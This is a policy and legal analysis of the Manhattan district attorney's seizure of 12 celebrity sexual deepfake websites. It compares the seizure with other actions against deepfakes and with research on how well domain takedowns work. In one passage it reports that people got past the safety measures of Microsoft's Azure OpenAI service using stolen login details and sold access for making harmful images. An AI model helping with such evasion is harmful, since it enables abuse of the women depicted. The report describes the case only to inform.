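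A New York court would probably try to uphold the seizure of a site that held almost nothing but NCII. That would be easiest if the judge had reviewed a sample of the videos and the owner could get a hearing within days. If the district attorney's office argued that a warrant alone let it keep the web address disabled for a year or two, *Fort Wayne Books* would directly support the owner.

### A site that also has lawful content

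A seizure is much harder to justify when a site also has lawful material. The forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, for example, carried ordinary pornography, which adults have a constitutional right to publish if it is not obscene. Seizing the forum's domain name would remove that pornography along with the deepfakes.

A federal court in Philadelphia dealt with this problem in *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* (2004). A Pennsylvania law let the state attorney general demand that internet providers block child pornography. The state usually sent providers an informal notice without going to a judge, and the providers blocked sites by their IP address or domain name. Because many websites share a server, attempts to block fewer than 400 sites cut off more than a million innocent ones. Blocking by domain name also cut off innocent pages when many people kept pages under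 one name.

The court struck down the law. Child pornography had no constitutional protection, but the law blocked far too much other material. The court also held that the state needed a final decision, after a hearing, before it could remove the material entirely. Blocking an address also blocked anything the owner might put there later, which the judge compared to banning future issues of a newspaper because of an old one.

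Bragg's office can distinguish its seizure from *Pappert* in two ways. It had a court order, and changing a domain's record affects only that name and the addresses under it, whereas blocking a shared server affects every site on it. The second point is convincing because the office chose specialist sites. But a seizure reaches further than Pennsylvania's blocks did, because it blocks visitors everywhere.

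For a mixed site, which hosts both lawful and unlawful material, an order to remove particular videos would restrict much less lawful speech than seizing the domain. If the operator ignored the order, prosecutors would have a better case for seizure. A seizure might also be easier to defend if the site had only a token amount of lawful material, since otherwise the owner of a deepfake site could protect it from seizure by adding a few film reviews. Courts have not set a percentage of lawful material at which a site counts as mixed.

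### Earlier seizures that went wrong

Federal agents had judges' approval in each of the following cases from 2010 and 2011.

On Friday, 11 February 2011, Department of Homeland Security agents seized mooo.com, a domain shared by about 84,000 websites, though they meant to act against only one of them. The service got the domain back by Sunday, but some visitors kept seeing the seizure notice for days because of stored records. The notice made owners of personal pages and small businesses look to friends and customers like suspected distributors of child abuse images. The department later acknowledged that it had seized the domain inadvertently.

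In November 2010 the government seized the domain name of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog it accused of copyright infringement. The agent's sworn statement cited songs that, according to the blog's owner, artists and record companies had sent him to promote. His lawyer spent months trying to find out what was happening, while the government obtained extra time to file a forfeiture case through court filings the lawyer was not allowed to see. It returned the domain name in December 2011 without ever filing the case. Court records unsealed in 2012 showed that officials had been waiting for evidence from the recording industry.

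This resembles the deepfake case because investigators cannot tell from a song file alone whether the record company allowed it to be posted, just as they cannot tell from a video alone whether the person in it consented. Consent is far less likely for a sexual deepfake of a film star, but investigators could still be wrong about a performer who licensed her likeness. In the Manhattan case, a victim's complaint is direct evidence that she did not consent to the images of her. The district attorney's office has not said how many of the other people depicted it had contacted before it got the order.

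At the start of 2011, federal prosecutors in Manhattan seized two web addresses of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts. Spanish courts had already found the site lawful in Spain. Its owner, Puerto 80, asked for the addresses back that June, arguing that the seizure was a prior restraint because the site also had discussion forums. Judge Paul Crotty refused in August. He noted that visitors could reach the site at other addresses and said that having to go elsewhere for discussion was not the substantial hardship that the forfeiture statute required.

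The government dropped the case in August 2012, shortly after a federal appeals court in another case had taken a narrow view of when linking to a video infringes copyright. By then, Puerto 80 had been without its domain names for about 19 months. Crotty's ruling is useful to prosecutors because it came from a federal court in Manhattan and treated the loss of an address as minor. But it does not bind a state judge, and Crotty was mainly applying a statute about hardship and did not hold a full trial of the First Amendment claim.

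### How could an owner get a domain back?

The constitutional guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes their property. The hearing can come afterwards if a warning would let the owner put the property out of reach. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 for a yacht, which could have sailed away. In 1993 it required a hearing before the government took a house, because a house can't be moved and officials can prevent its sale without seizing it.

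A domain name is somewhere in between. Its owner could move it to a foreign registrar if he knew that a seizure was coming, which is a reason to seize it without notice. But a court could have the registrar lock the name, then hold a hearing before redirecting visitors. The lock would prevent a transfer without taking down any speech. Prosecutors would answer that it also leaves the videos up and gives the operator time to tell his customers where to find him next.

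After a domain name is seized under a warrant, the owner's natural first step is to ask the New York court that issued the warrant to return the name. That court keeps control of seized property until it decides who gets it, according to a federal decision about the Manhattan office's efforts to recover an ancient bronze, quoted in *C.D.Cal.: Suit over NYC DA’s subpoena for possession of a stolen antiquity*. The owner could argue that the judge lacked probable cause, that the warrant did not cover a domain name, or that the court had no power over an out-of-state registrar. He could also raise the free-speech objections. Article 690, New York's search warrant law, sets no timetable for hearing them, but *Heller* requires a prompt hearing for expressive material if the owner asks for one.

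If the office charged him, he could also ask the trial court to exclude evidence that police obtained with the warrant. Suing in federal court would be harder, since federal judges usually avoid interfering with an ongoing state criminal case.

When federal agents seize a domain, its owner can ask for it back under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which covers property lost to the government through an unlawful search or in any other way. Sky Global invoked the rule in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Return of Property*, which sought domains that the government had taken in March and May 2021 under warrants it had not disclosed.

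The company Cactil relied on the same rule in a petition over its website, MyChargeBack.com, first filed under seal in July 2024. Cactil said the investigation concerned only its cryptocurrency recovery work, not its work on disputed credit card payments. The notice on its website was nevertheless supposed to be a "public service", according to the company's filings in *Cactil LLC v. United States* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. A seizure notice can therefore affect a whole business when investigators suspect only part of it, and the owner may spend a long time contesting it under seal.

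The owners of the 12 sites have a right to contest the seizure, but an owner who did so would have to identify himself, and a sworn statement about how he runs the site could become evidence against him.

News reports and searches up to early December 2026 show no owner of the 12 domains contesting the seizure, though one may have done so in sealed proceedings. If nobody contests it, the order will stay in force without a judge hearing the owners' side. The lack of a challenge will be stronger evidence that the owners fear prosecution than that the seizure was constitutional.

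## How does this seizure compare with other actions against sexual deepfakes?

The Manhattan operation seized more websites at once than any other known operation against celebrity deepfakes. But a federal operation three months earlier apparently involved more than ten times as many victims. Investigators in that operation also got a server and a suspect, and Bragg's office has announced neither. Other authorities have targeted the people who upload deepfakes, the businesses that sell nudification tools, and the search and payment companies that bring those businesses customers and money.

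| Who acted | Legal basis | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan district attorney, September 2026 | New York's intimate-image law | 12 celebrity deepfake sites | Took 12 domains, announced no charges |
| US, French and Italian authorities, June 2026 | TAKE IT DOWN Act and French criminal law | CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com | Took two domains and a server, one arrest |
| US and French authorities, October 2026 | Federal seizure warrant | A site selling stolen intimate images | Took two domains, two arrests |
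| Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn, May 2026 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Two alleged uploaders | Two arrests |
| Federal prosecutors in Ohio, 2026 | TAKE IT DOWN Act and laws on cyberstalking and child abuse material | James Strahler | 15 years in prison |
| San Francisco city attorney, from August 2024 | Civil suit under California and federal law | Owners of 16 nudification sites | By June 2025, ten sites offline or blocked in California and a $100,000 settlement |
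| Microsoft, from December 2024 | Civil suit over misuse of its systems | People who sold access to its image generator | Took one website, named four defendants |
| 47 attorneys general, August 2025 | None (letters) | Search and payment companies | A request for information and voluntary action |

### The CFAKE case

CFAKE is the closest match to the Manhattan sites. It published fabricated sexual images of famous women at CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, and made its money from advertising.

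Italy's postal police, who also handle internet crime, told American law enforcement about the site, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. American authorities seized its server in the United States. On 5 May 2026 the Justice Department's computer crime section passed the server and its findings to prosecutors in Paris, because a Frenchman appeared to be running the site. The Paris prosecutor's office gave the case to the gendarmerie, which arrested a 47-year-old computer specialist in Nice on 10 June (Parquet de Paris, 2026). He had no criminal record.

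American authorities seized the two domains on 11 or 12 June (the two countries' announcements differ by a day) under a warrant for violations of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The New Jersey office called it the first domain seizure under that law. Paris prosecutors asked for the suspect to stay in custody until his trial on 7 July, nine weeks after the American tip. In the Manhattan case, no charges were public nearly twelve weeks after the announcement.

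The countries shared evidence under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime. It allows one country to send evidence to another without waiting for a request, as the Americans did here. The Council of Europe sponsors the treaty, and its *United States, Italy and France* lists the powers involved. Investigators can have data preserved before anyone deletes it, make companies produce records, and search and seize computers. The list also includes computer-related forgery, which the treaty's members must outlaw. That could help with a country that has no deepfake law, since governments often help each other only when both treat the conduct as criminal.

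Handing the case to Paris was probably the only practical way to get the man to trial, because France does not extradite its own citizens. Bragg may eventually have a similar problem, because a misdemeanor is a poor basis for an extradition request. If an operator of one of the 12 sites lives in a country with a deepfake law, Bragg's office could send its evidence there through the Justice Department and let local prosecutors bring the case.

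French prosecutors also had a law aimed at people who run websites. They accused the man of administering a platform that enabled illegal transactions, which has been a crime in France since January 2023 and carries up to seven years in prison and a €500,000 fine. They also accused him of complicity in spreading sexual deepfakes, a crime since May 2024 that carries up to three years and €75,000 when committed online. Running such a site in France can therefore bring more than twice the prison term of posting a deepfake on it. Section 230 may prevent New York from punishing the operator at all if other people supplied the videos.

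A drawback of the French approach is that its crime of running a platform is worded broadly enough to reach services far more general than CFAKE. French authorities used the same offence in their 2024 case against Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, who denies wrongdoing. Most of Telegram's hundreds of millions of users do nothing illegal on it, so a site full of fake nudes is a much easier case.

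The outcome of the CFAKE trial is unclear. On 8 July the television presenter Karine Le Marchand told her Instagram followers that a Paris court had just convicted a man who put her head on other people's bodies in pornographic poses and resold the results. He received a two-year prison sentence, with one year suspended and one served under an electronic tag, and had to pay a €10,000 penalty and €5,000 in damages to her, according to Puremédias' *C'est la première fois qu'un tribunal français statue sur ce genre d'infractions* (2026). She called it the first French ruling on this kind of offence.

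The date and court chamber match the CFAKE trial. But she did not name the site. She also described someone who made fakes and resold them, while prosecutors had accused the man from Nice of running a site that carried advertising. She may have meant a different defendant.

### Was the Manhattan seizure the largest?

Bragg's office called its action the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake websites but did not say how it measured size. The claim holds by number of domains, with 12 compared with CFAKE's two. Those two also seem to have led to a single website, since both governments refer to only one.

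The claim does not appear to hold when measured by the number of people depicted. The Paris prosecutor's office reported 14,000 victims from all over the world, in more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos. It did not explain how it counted them. If it used the names in the site's index, for instance, it might have counted a woman twice because users had spelled her name two ways. But the count would have to be almost twelve times too high for the true number to match the 1,200 in the Manhattan case.

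Bragg's best defence is that his claim covers only "AI-generated" material. CFAKE opened in 2007, ten years before Reddit users started making AI face swaps, so people must have made its oldest images with ordinary photo-editing software. By 2026 the site was adding about 50 items a day, a rate that would have built its archive in about 17 years. It had therefore probably grown fairly steadily since it opened, and perhaps half of its archive is older than deepfakes. But if only a tenth of the 14,000 people on CFAKE appeared in AI-made material, that would still be more people than all 12 Manhattan sites depicted.

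The Manhattan sites might have had more videos than CFAKE, since the rough estimate based on MrDeepFakes would give them about twice as many. The district attorney's office could resolve the question by publishing a count.

MrDeepFakes depicted about three times as many people as the Manhattan sites. It closed after journalists investigated it, and no prosecutor had announced seizing it, so it does not contradict Bragg's claim.

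Other descriptions of CFAKE's size vary. The New Jersey prosecutors wrote of hundreds of thousands of images and videos, which fits the French count, while the Council of Europe gives only "thousands". CyberScoop's *US, France, and Italian authorities shut down massive deepfake porn site* calls the operation one of the largest seizures since the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect, which is confusing because it was the first domain seizure under the Act.

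A large archive did not necessarily make CFAKE a large business. It had 200,000 user accounts and nearly 4 million views a month, but the gendarmes found only 34.7 ether, a cryptocurrency, which the Paris prosecutors valued at €48,521 and described as advertising income. The suspect could have spent or hidden more. (CyberScoop puts the sum at a little over $48,000 and Malwarebytes' *deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) at around $64,000. At the exchange rate that Malwarebytes uses for the French fines, it was about $56,000.)

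### The October seizure of a stolen-image site

American and French investigators worked together again in October 2026, this time against a site that sold stolen intimate images of young women and girls. A federal court authorised the seizure of two domains, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). Many of the albums the site sold included the victims' personal details. It advertised one collection as 6,200 private files from hacked social media accounts. Investigators found that the site sold child sexual abuse material despite carrying warnings against it.

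French police arrested two brothers, aged 21 and 25, and seized €700,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Reuters' *France arrests brothers suspected of running site with nude images* (2026). The American announcement mentions only a 25-year-old, the suspected main administrator. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said the site depicted more than 17,000 women and girls. That is more people than CFAKE depicted, but the French site's images were real, so the case doesn't affect Bragg's claim about deepfakes.

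The brothers allegedly had more than 14 times as much cryptocurrency as the gendarmes found in Nice, though CFAKE had been running for 19 years. One likely reason is that the brothers' site charged for its images, while CFAKE relied on advertising. The Manhattan sites also sold videos, so CFAKE's low revenue doesn't reliably indicate what their operators earned.

In both of the joint cases, police arrested someone within about two days of the domain seizure. Timing matters because a seizure notice warns the operator, who may delete files, move money or leave the country. Bragg's office announced its seizure while the suspects were still free, as it had with the stolen-card shops a year earlier.

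There is good reason to seize a deepfake site without waiting, because it can gain viewers every day it stays up and investigators may need months to find out who runs it. The office may also have copied the evidence it needed before anyone saw the seizure notice. But if it did not know who the operators were by then, the seizure may have made them harder to find.

### Charging the people who post deepfakes

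Prosecutors cannot easily justify seizing a large pornography site over a few users' deepfakes, but they can charge those users. In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges under the TAKE IT DOWN Act against Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas.

Shannon allegedly posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes of about 90 women to a site for sharing adult material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The albums drew millions of views. Hernandez allegedly posted about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, which drew nearly a million views. His albums began with ordinary pictures of a woman, which then changed into fake images of her undressed or having sex. The men allegedly depicted actresses, singers and political figures, and Hernandez allegedly also depicted women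 who were not public figures. Prosecutors say some of the victims were acquaintances of the defendants.

These are allegations, and the law presumes both men innocent. Each faces up to two years in prison.

The prosecutors counted only albums from about 19 May 2025 onwards. The Act became law that day, and they cannot charge anyone under it for earlier posts. Even so, the two men allegedly depicted about 140 women between them in a year, if no woman appears in both sets, which is more than a tenth of the Manhattan total.

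Charging uploaders under the federal law has clear advantages. Section 230 doesn't protect them, nor does claiming they meant no harm, and nobody loses access to lawful material. Federal prosecutors can also have people in other states arrested more easily than Bragg can. For example, FBI agents arrested Hernandez in Texas for a case in Brooklyn. Bragg would have to ask Texas to extradite him, and states seldom extradite people for misdemeanors.

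Prosecuting people individually is slow because investigators have to connect each account to a person. Meanwhile, the site stays open and other people's copies stay up. Even the small minority who supplied most of MrDeepFakes' videos numbered in the hundreds, and no prosecutor has attempted nearly that many cases.

In September 2026 a court sentenced James Strahler, an Ohio man and the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, to 15 years in prison. His case also included much worse crimes, so the sentence is not a guide to the usual punishment for sexual deepfakes alone.

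He had pleaded guilty in April to cyberstalking, producing child sexual abuse material and publishing digital forgeries, Malwarebytes reports. The case involved more than 700 images and animations posted to a child sexual abuse site. He had also sent deepfake material to at least six women and one item to a victim's coworkers. Investigators found over 3,000 abuse images on his devices, some real and some AI-generated, according to Cole, and his crimes included threats of violence.

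The cyberstalking, the threats and the real images were not deepfake offences. Some of the child abuse material was AI-generated, but such material carries far heavier penalties than fakes of adults. Someone whose only crime was selling fake videos of film stars would face a much shorter sentence than Strahler's.

He also seems to have used his deepfakes of adults to harass particular women, which makes intent to harm much easier to prove. He would have been a stronger candidate for prosecution under New York's intimate-image law than the typical seller on a celebrity site.

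### San Francisco's suit against nudification sites

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, filed a civil suit in August 2024 against the owners of the 16 most-visited websites that let people make fake nudes of real women and girls. He did not know who some of the owners were until March 2025, when his office filed a new complaint that named more defendants and more sites. The defendants included at least two Estonian companies.

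The first settlement came that May. Briver LLC, which allegedly ran two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent court order barring it from running any site that makes nonconsensual deepfake pornography, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Before they closed, the sites let users make fake nudes of children as well as adults.

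Unlike a domain seizure, an order like this binds the company and its owners. They would break it by opening the same business at a new address, and a court could then punish them without a new trial over the original images. If one of the 12 sites that Bragg's office seized reappears at a new address, the office will probably need another warrant.

A city attorney also has a lighter burden of proof, because in a civil case he has to show only that his allegations are more likely true than not. California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws that Chiu used, covers business practices that break other laws, so it suits a case against a company that sells an illegal service to strangers. The sites' advertising could help him too. One site suggested that a man would be wasting his time taking a woman on dates when he could use the site to get nudes of her. Its owner would find it hard to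 argue that he assumed women had agreed.

Section 230 is also less of an obstacle here, because the company's own software produces the fake nude.

Financial penalties look like the weakest part of these actions. California's law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so Briver's $100,000 payment equals the maximum for only 40 violations. A nudification site charging 50 cents an image, near the top of the usual price range, would earn that much from 200,000 images. The size of Briver's business is not public, so it is unclear whether the payment was crippling or trivial.

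Chiu's office reported that by 2 June 2025, ten of the most-visited nudification sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California". A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, including people in New York, whereas a domain seizure blocks visitors everywhere. Some of the closures resembled Bragg's method, because certain registrars and registries helped Chiu's office take sites down.

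The suit was continuing against the other defendants. Those abroad with no money or business in the United States can ignore a California court, so a seizure or an uncooperative registrar may affect them more than a judgment would.

Still, San Francisco's focus on nudification tools is probably closer to what most victims need. Chiu's office cited a California middle school where fake nudes of 16 eighth-grade students circulated in February 2024. Closing the 12 Manhattan sites would not have helped those students, though closing a nudification tool would not have removed the images already circulating at their school either.

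### Microsoft's suit

According to Greig, Microsoft sued six developers who misused its Azure OpenAI service, which rents out OpenAI's models, to create sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft first sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It accused them of using customers' exposed login details to get into its AI services, bypassing the safety measures, and selling access to others along with instructions for making harmful images. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. Together these are the six people Greig mentioned.

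A company in this position has advantages over a prosecutor. It has records of who used its systems and how, and it can shut off their access the same day without asking a judge. Its legal claim is also simpler, because it has to prove that the defendants broke into or misused its service, and whether they meant to harm an actress hardly matters.

That also means the suit mainly protects Microsoft. The women depicted are not parties, and a judgment against the defendants would not give them damages or remove images already shared. A company also has little reason to sue over a model it does not control, such as the free ones people run on their own computers.

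So the suit is a good way to protect a particular commercial generator, but it probably does less to curb the trade as a whole. It may even push some users towards downloaded models, which have fewer restrictions.

### Asking search and payment companies to help

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general from American states and territories, including New York's, wrote to search and payment companies about deepfake pornography. They asked what the companies were doing to limit it and urged them to do more. Search companies could filter out links to tools for making deepfakes, and payment companies could refuse to handle money for businesses that sell access to those tools, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). (The announcement describes California as joining 47 others, but it lists only 46.)

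Targeting search results is attractive because celebrity deepfake sites depend on them. If Google stopped listing the sites, they would lose visitors even if nobody knew who ran them or which country they were in. A search company can also apply one rule to thousands of domains, while a prosecutor has to find and seize each one.

But the two examples in the California announcement concern tools for making deepfakes. A search company could fully adopt that suggestion and still list sites that sell finished videos, like the 12 in the Manhattan case.

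Filtering can also remove too much. A woman who searches for her own name and "deepfake" may want to find out whether videos of her exist, or how to get them taken down. A crude filter would hide news reports and advice along with the pornography. A better one would rank the deepfake sites lower and leave the other results alone. That takes more work, but a large search company seems well able to do it.

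Payment companies can refuse to process a site's card payments, which is a blunter measure. The site then loses impulsive customers, since many people will not buy cryptocurrency to get one video. Committed buyers will, and some nudification sites already use intermediaries that turn a card payment into cryptocurrency. Banks and card companies may also protect themselves by dropping adult businesses in general, including performers who sell lawful videos of themselves. They have a strong incentive to be overcautious, because avoiding a dispute with 47 attorneys general is worth much more to them than keeping one small customer.

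The letters from the attorneys general were only requests. Section 230 generally protects a search engine from state liability for listing other people's pages, so they had few ways to force search companies to comply. Payment companies face more legal risk, because knowingly handling the proceeds of a crime can itself be a crime. A domain seizure, unlike a letter, takes effect whether or not the site's owner agrees. But the letters were easy to send, and if even one large search company changed its rules, that could affect far more sites than Bragg's office could seize.

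New York officials have also begun dealing with AI companies more directly. The state attorney general launched an AI unit in November 2026, and in December district attorneys appealed to AI companies over gun violence. Both efforts are closer to an "AI crackdown" than Bragg's seizure was, though neither is mainly about sexual deepfakes.

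## Do domain seizures reduce the supply of sexual deepfakes?

Seizing a deepfake site's domain name probably keeps most of its visitors away, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that it reduces the number of sexual deepfakes people make and watch. After similar crackdowns on other online trades, business usually recovered within weeks or months, though closing many sites at once had a larger effect than closing one.

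Sceptics expect the operators to buy new domain names and reopen within days, since a seizure leaves their files in place. Supporters expect the reopened site to earn much less, because it starts with no search ranking, every old link leads to a police notice, and customers may hesitate to pay a site that has already vanished once. Both can be right, since an operator can reopen the next morning and still lose nine-tenths of his visitors to a competitor.

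To tell whether the seizure reduced the supply of sexual deepfakes, researchers would need to know how many people visited the 12 sites beforehand, and how many visited their replacements and competitors afterwards. Counting how many of the 12 came back would not be enough. Researchers would also need to compare the number of new videos and requests across the whole trade with what the earlier trend predicted, because a fast-growing trade can lose a large site and still end the year bigger. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office may already have a little of this data, since whoever runs the notice on the seized addresses can record how many people still try to visit them.

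### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

The nearest precedent is the closure of MrDeepFakes, a marketplace and video site for celebrity deepfakes, in early May 2025. Its operators wrote on the home page that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that they had lost too much data to continue (WUSF, 2025). They said they would not relaunch and warned that any site claiming to be a new MrDeepFakes would be fake (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025).

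Why the provider left is unclear. Cole notes that the closure followed an investigation of the site by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the German magazine Der Spiegel and the investigative group Bellingcat. The House of Representatives had also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week before the closure, so the provider may have feared legal liability as well as bad publicity.

If the operators were telling the truth, they lost an essential supplier and some of their data, which is more than they would lose in a domain seizure. If closing a site can reduce the supply of deepfakes, this closure should have had a good chance of doing so.

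MrDeepFakes launched about a week after Reddit closed its deepfakes community in February 2018, and many of that community's members moved there, according to Ding and colleagues.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for a similar move in 2025. They counted weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, rather than following individual MrDeepFakes users. The sites were a large pornography forum, a site for sharing pornographic images, and an anonymous message board where people ask strangers for sexual pictures. They compared each deepfake section with a mix of the same site's other pornography sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. The difference after the vote is their estimate of the combined effect of the new law and the closure.

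| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap after the House vote |
|---|---|---|
| Forum, fakes of well-known people | Posts | 737 more |
| Forum, fakes of well-known people | Newly active contributors | 111 more |
| Image site, "AI-generated" | Posts | 103 more |
| Image site, "Fakes" | Posts | 17 more, not significant |
| Image site, "Celebrities" | Posts | 65 fewer, not significant |
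| Message board, adult requests | Posts | 3,294 more |

Nothing here suggests that the trade shrank. The forum's gain was about half of the relevant section's average weekly posts over the whole period, and the message board's was about a third. The forum is the best comparison for the Manhattan sites because its rules limit the section to adults with some public profile.

It is less clear that MrDeepFakes users caused the increase. From its launch to late 2023, MrDeepFakes gained about 160 posts a week on average. Even if every uploader had moved to the forum and kept up that pace, their posts would account for less than a quarter of the forum's extra posts. This comparison is rough, because MrDeepFakes may have been busier by 2025 and a forum post may contain only a picture. The increase also began in mid-March, weeks before the closure.

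The message board is a poor match for a different reason. The researchers read 1,000 of its opening posts and classed 86 percent as requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. People who want those images were not the main customers of a celebrity site. The board had also been offline for much of April, which makes the comparison less reliable. With only nine other sections to compare it with, the statistical test could not have produced a strong result.

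Better software is a more likely explanation for much of the growth. AI tools improved quickly during 2025, which would have boosted deepfake sections more than sections for amateur photos or vintage pornography even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the law and the closure caused the increases, but their method can't show this. Their evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that people posted more deepfakes after the largest specialist site disappeared and Congress passed a criminal law. Without the closure and the law, people might have posted even more.

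The study also counts posts, not views, and some casual MrDeepFakes viewers may simply have stopped looking.

### Do seized sites come back?

Researchers have measured the effect of domain seizures much better for "booters", websites that charge perhaps $20 a month to flood a target, such as another website, with internet traffic until it stops working. Many customers use them to knock opponents out of online games. Police have seized booter domains several times, and researchers can count the attacks before and after.

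The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters on 14 December 2022, about half of those operating at the time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours.

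The reopened sites drew 80 to 90 percent less traffic at their new addresses than at their old ones, although most had changed only the ending of the address. Operators announced the new addresses on the messaging service Telegram and offered customers extra days to make up for the interruption. Some operators gave up anyway, including one who put his source code up for sale and another who advertised for freelance programming work.

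Almost half of the operators whose domains were seized in December did not return, and those who did lost most of their traffic. But the May figures suggest that a first seizure removes the less committed operators, and that those who remain know how to respond to another.

A celebrity deepfake site might lose an even larger share of its visitors than a booter does. Booters have subscribers who follow them on Telegram, while many deepfake viewers arrive by searching for an actress's name and may not remember which site they used. The site's new address will not appear near the top of those searches at first, but another deepfake site will, so competitors gain visitors.

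Losing a convenient way to pay can also drive customers away. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research which found that, after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. But that booter probably stayed profitable. A domain seizure does not close payment accounts, and a marketplace that already takes cryptocurrency, as MrDeepFakes did, has less to lose if they are closed.

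Companies went much further than taking a domain when they cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. In September 2022, after forum members had targeted a Canadian transgender activist, the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum. Other protection services, a domain provider and several large network operators then cut it off too. The forum was completely offline for a week in September and again for a week in October. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) draws on a full copy of the forum's roughly 10 million public posts, along with estimates of visits to its six main addresses.

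The forum survived, but by the end of the year its posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Members moved to Telegram while the forum was down and went back when it reopened. No noticeable number moved to the forum's main rival.

The researchers also report that about 87 percent of casual members left, compared with half of the core members. The figure for casual members is probably misleading, because it appears to include everyone who had posted occasionally since 2013, and many of them must have lost interest years before anyone tried to close the forum. The fall in daily activity is a better measure of the effect.

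That fall is encouraging, but the deepfake trade would probably shrink less. Kiwi Farms members wanted to talk to each other and could not get that from a rival forum, whereas a man looking for a fake video of a particular singer can watch it on any site that has it.

The attempt to close Kiwi Farms also drew attention to it. When Cloudflare withdrew its services, worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits jumped for a few days. Bragg's office has avoided some of this publicity by not releasing the full list of seized domains.

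### Does the whole trade shrink?

Seizures have reduced booter attacks only briefly. After the December 2022 operation, the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the operation may explain only part of the drop. The May 2023 seizures had no clear effect. The two largest booters, which reported carrying out more than half of all attacks, survived both operations, and new small ones filled much of the gap left by those that were seized.

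Collier and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier years, after adjusting for the season and the underlying growth in attacks:

| What happened | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Police took down the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seized 15 domains and arrested three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| A hacking forum closed its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |

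The operation against many booters worked better than the one against a single booter. Customers can find plenty of replacements when one site closes, but after a mass closure they may find sites that do not work. Some of the smaller booters could not handle the rush of new customers. This supports Bragg's decision to seize 12 sites together.

But the district attorney's office has announced no arrests, while the December 2018 operation included three. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective. An operator in custody cannot reopen his site the next day. One of the booters seized in December 2018 returned under a similar name the following March, just as attacks began to grow again.

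The longest fall came after the hacking forum's booter section closed, without any seizure. That section had been the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them, so closing it made every booter harder to find. Search engines play the same role for celebrity deepfakes. Seizing 12 addresses removes 12 results from a search for an actress's name and leaves the rest.

Police advertising also worked surprisingly well. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid for Google ads warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. The researchers think the ads put off new customers who had assumed booters were more or less legal. Some deepfake buyers may believe the same about fake videos, and a notice on a seized site could correct a few of them.

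Sex advertising is a less encouraging precedent. In 2018 two large American sites closed soon after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith that found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law.

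This could easily happen with deepfakes. The forum that gained so many posts in 2025 already runs several copies of its site at different addresses, uses more than one registrar and appears to have its infrastructure in Belize. As far as the researchers could tell, it ignores removal requests. If a prosecutor closes a specialist site with the help of an American registrar, its users may move to a forum like this one.

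Research on film piracy supports closing many sites at once. British courts have ordered internet providers to block certain pirate sites. Brett Danaher and colleagues found that when providers blocked one large site in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites or got around the block, and their use of legal services did not increase. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, people pirated less and used paid legal services more.

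The British orders covered major piracy sites, but nobody outside Bragg's office knows how popular his 12 sites were, so the seizure may not be comparable to the blocking of 19 sites, even though 12 is closer to 19 than to one. Film pirates could also subscribe to a streaming service and watch the same film legally, whereas a fake sex video of someone who never agreed to it has no licensed version. Ordinary pornography may satisfy some viewers, but probably not those who want to see a particular woman.

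### What is different about deepfakes?

Even a six-week fall in booter attacks prevented harm permanently, because the attacks that nobody bought in that time never happened. A deepfake that disappears from the internet can reappear unchanged if anyone kept a copy. A six-week gap in its availability still helps the woman in it, but only by sparing her six weeks' worth of viewers.

New videos may be easier to reduce than old ones. A few hundred people uploaded almost everything on MrDeepFakes, so if losing the site made even half of them stop, the supply of new celebrity deepfakes could fall sharply. Sellers have the most reason to stop when customers disappear, but the free requests on the message board suggest that many hobbyists will make these images without pay.

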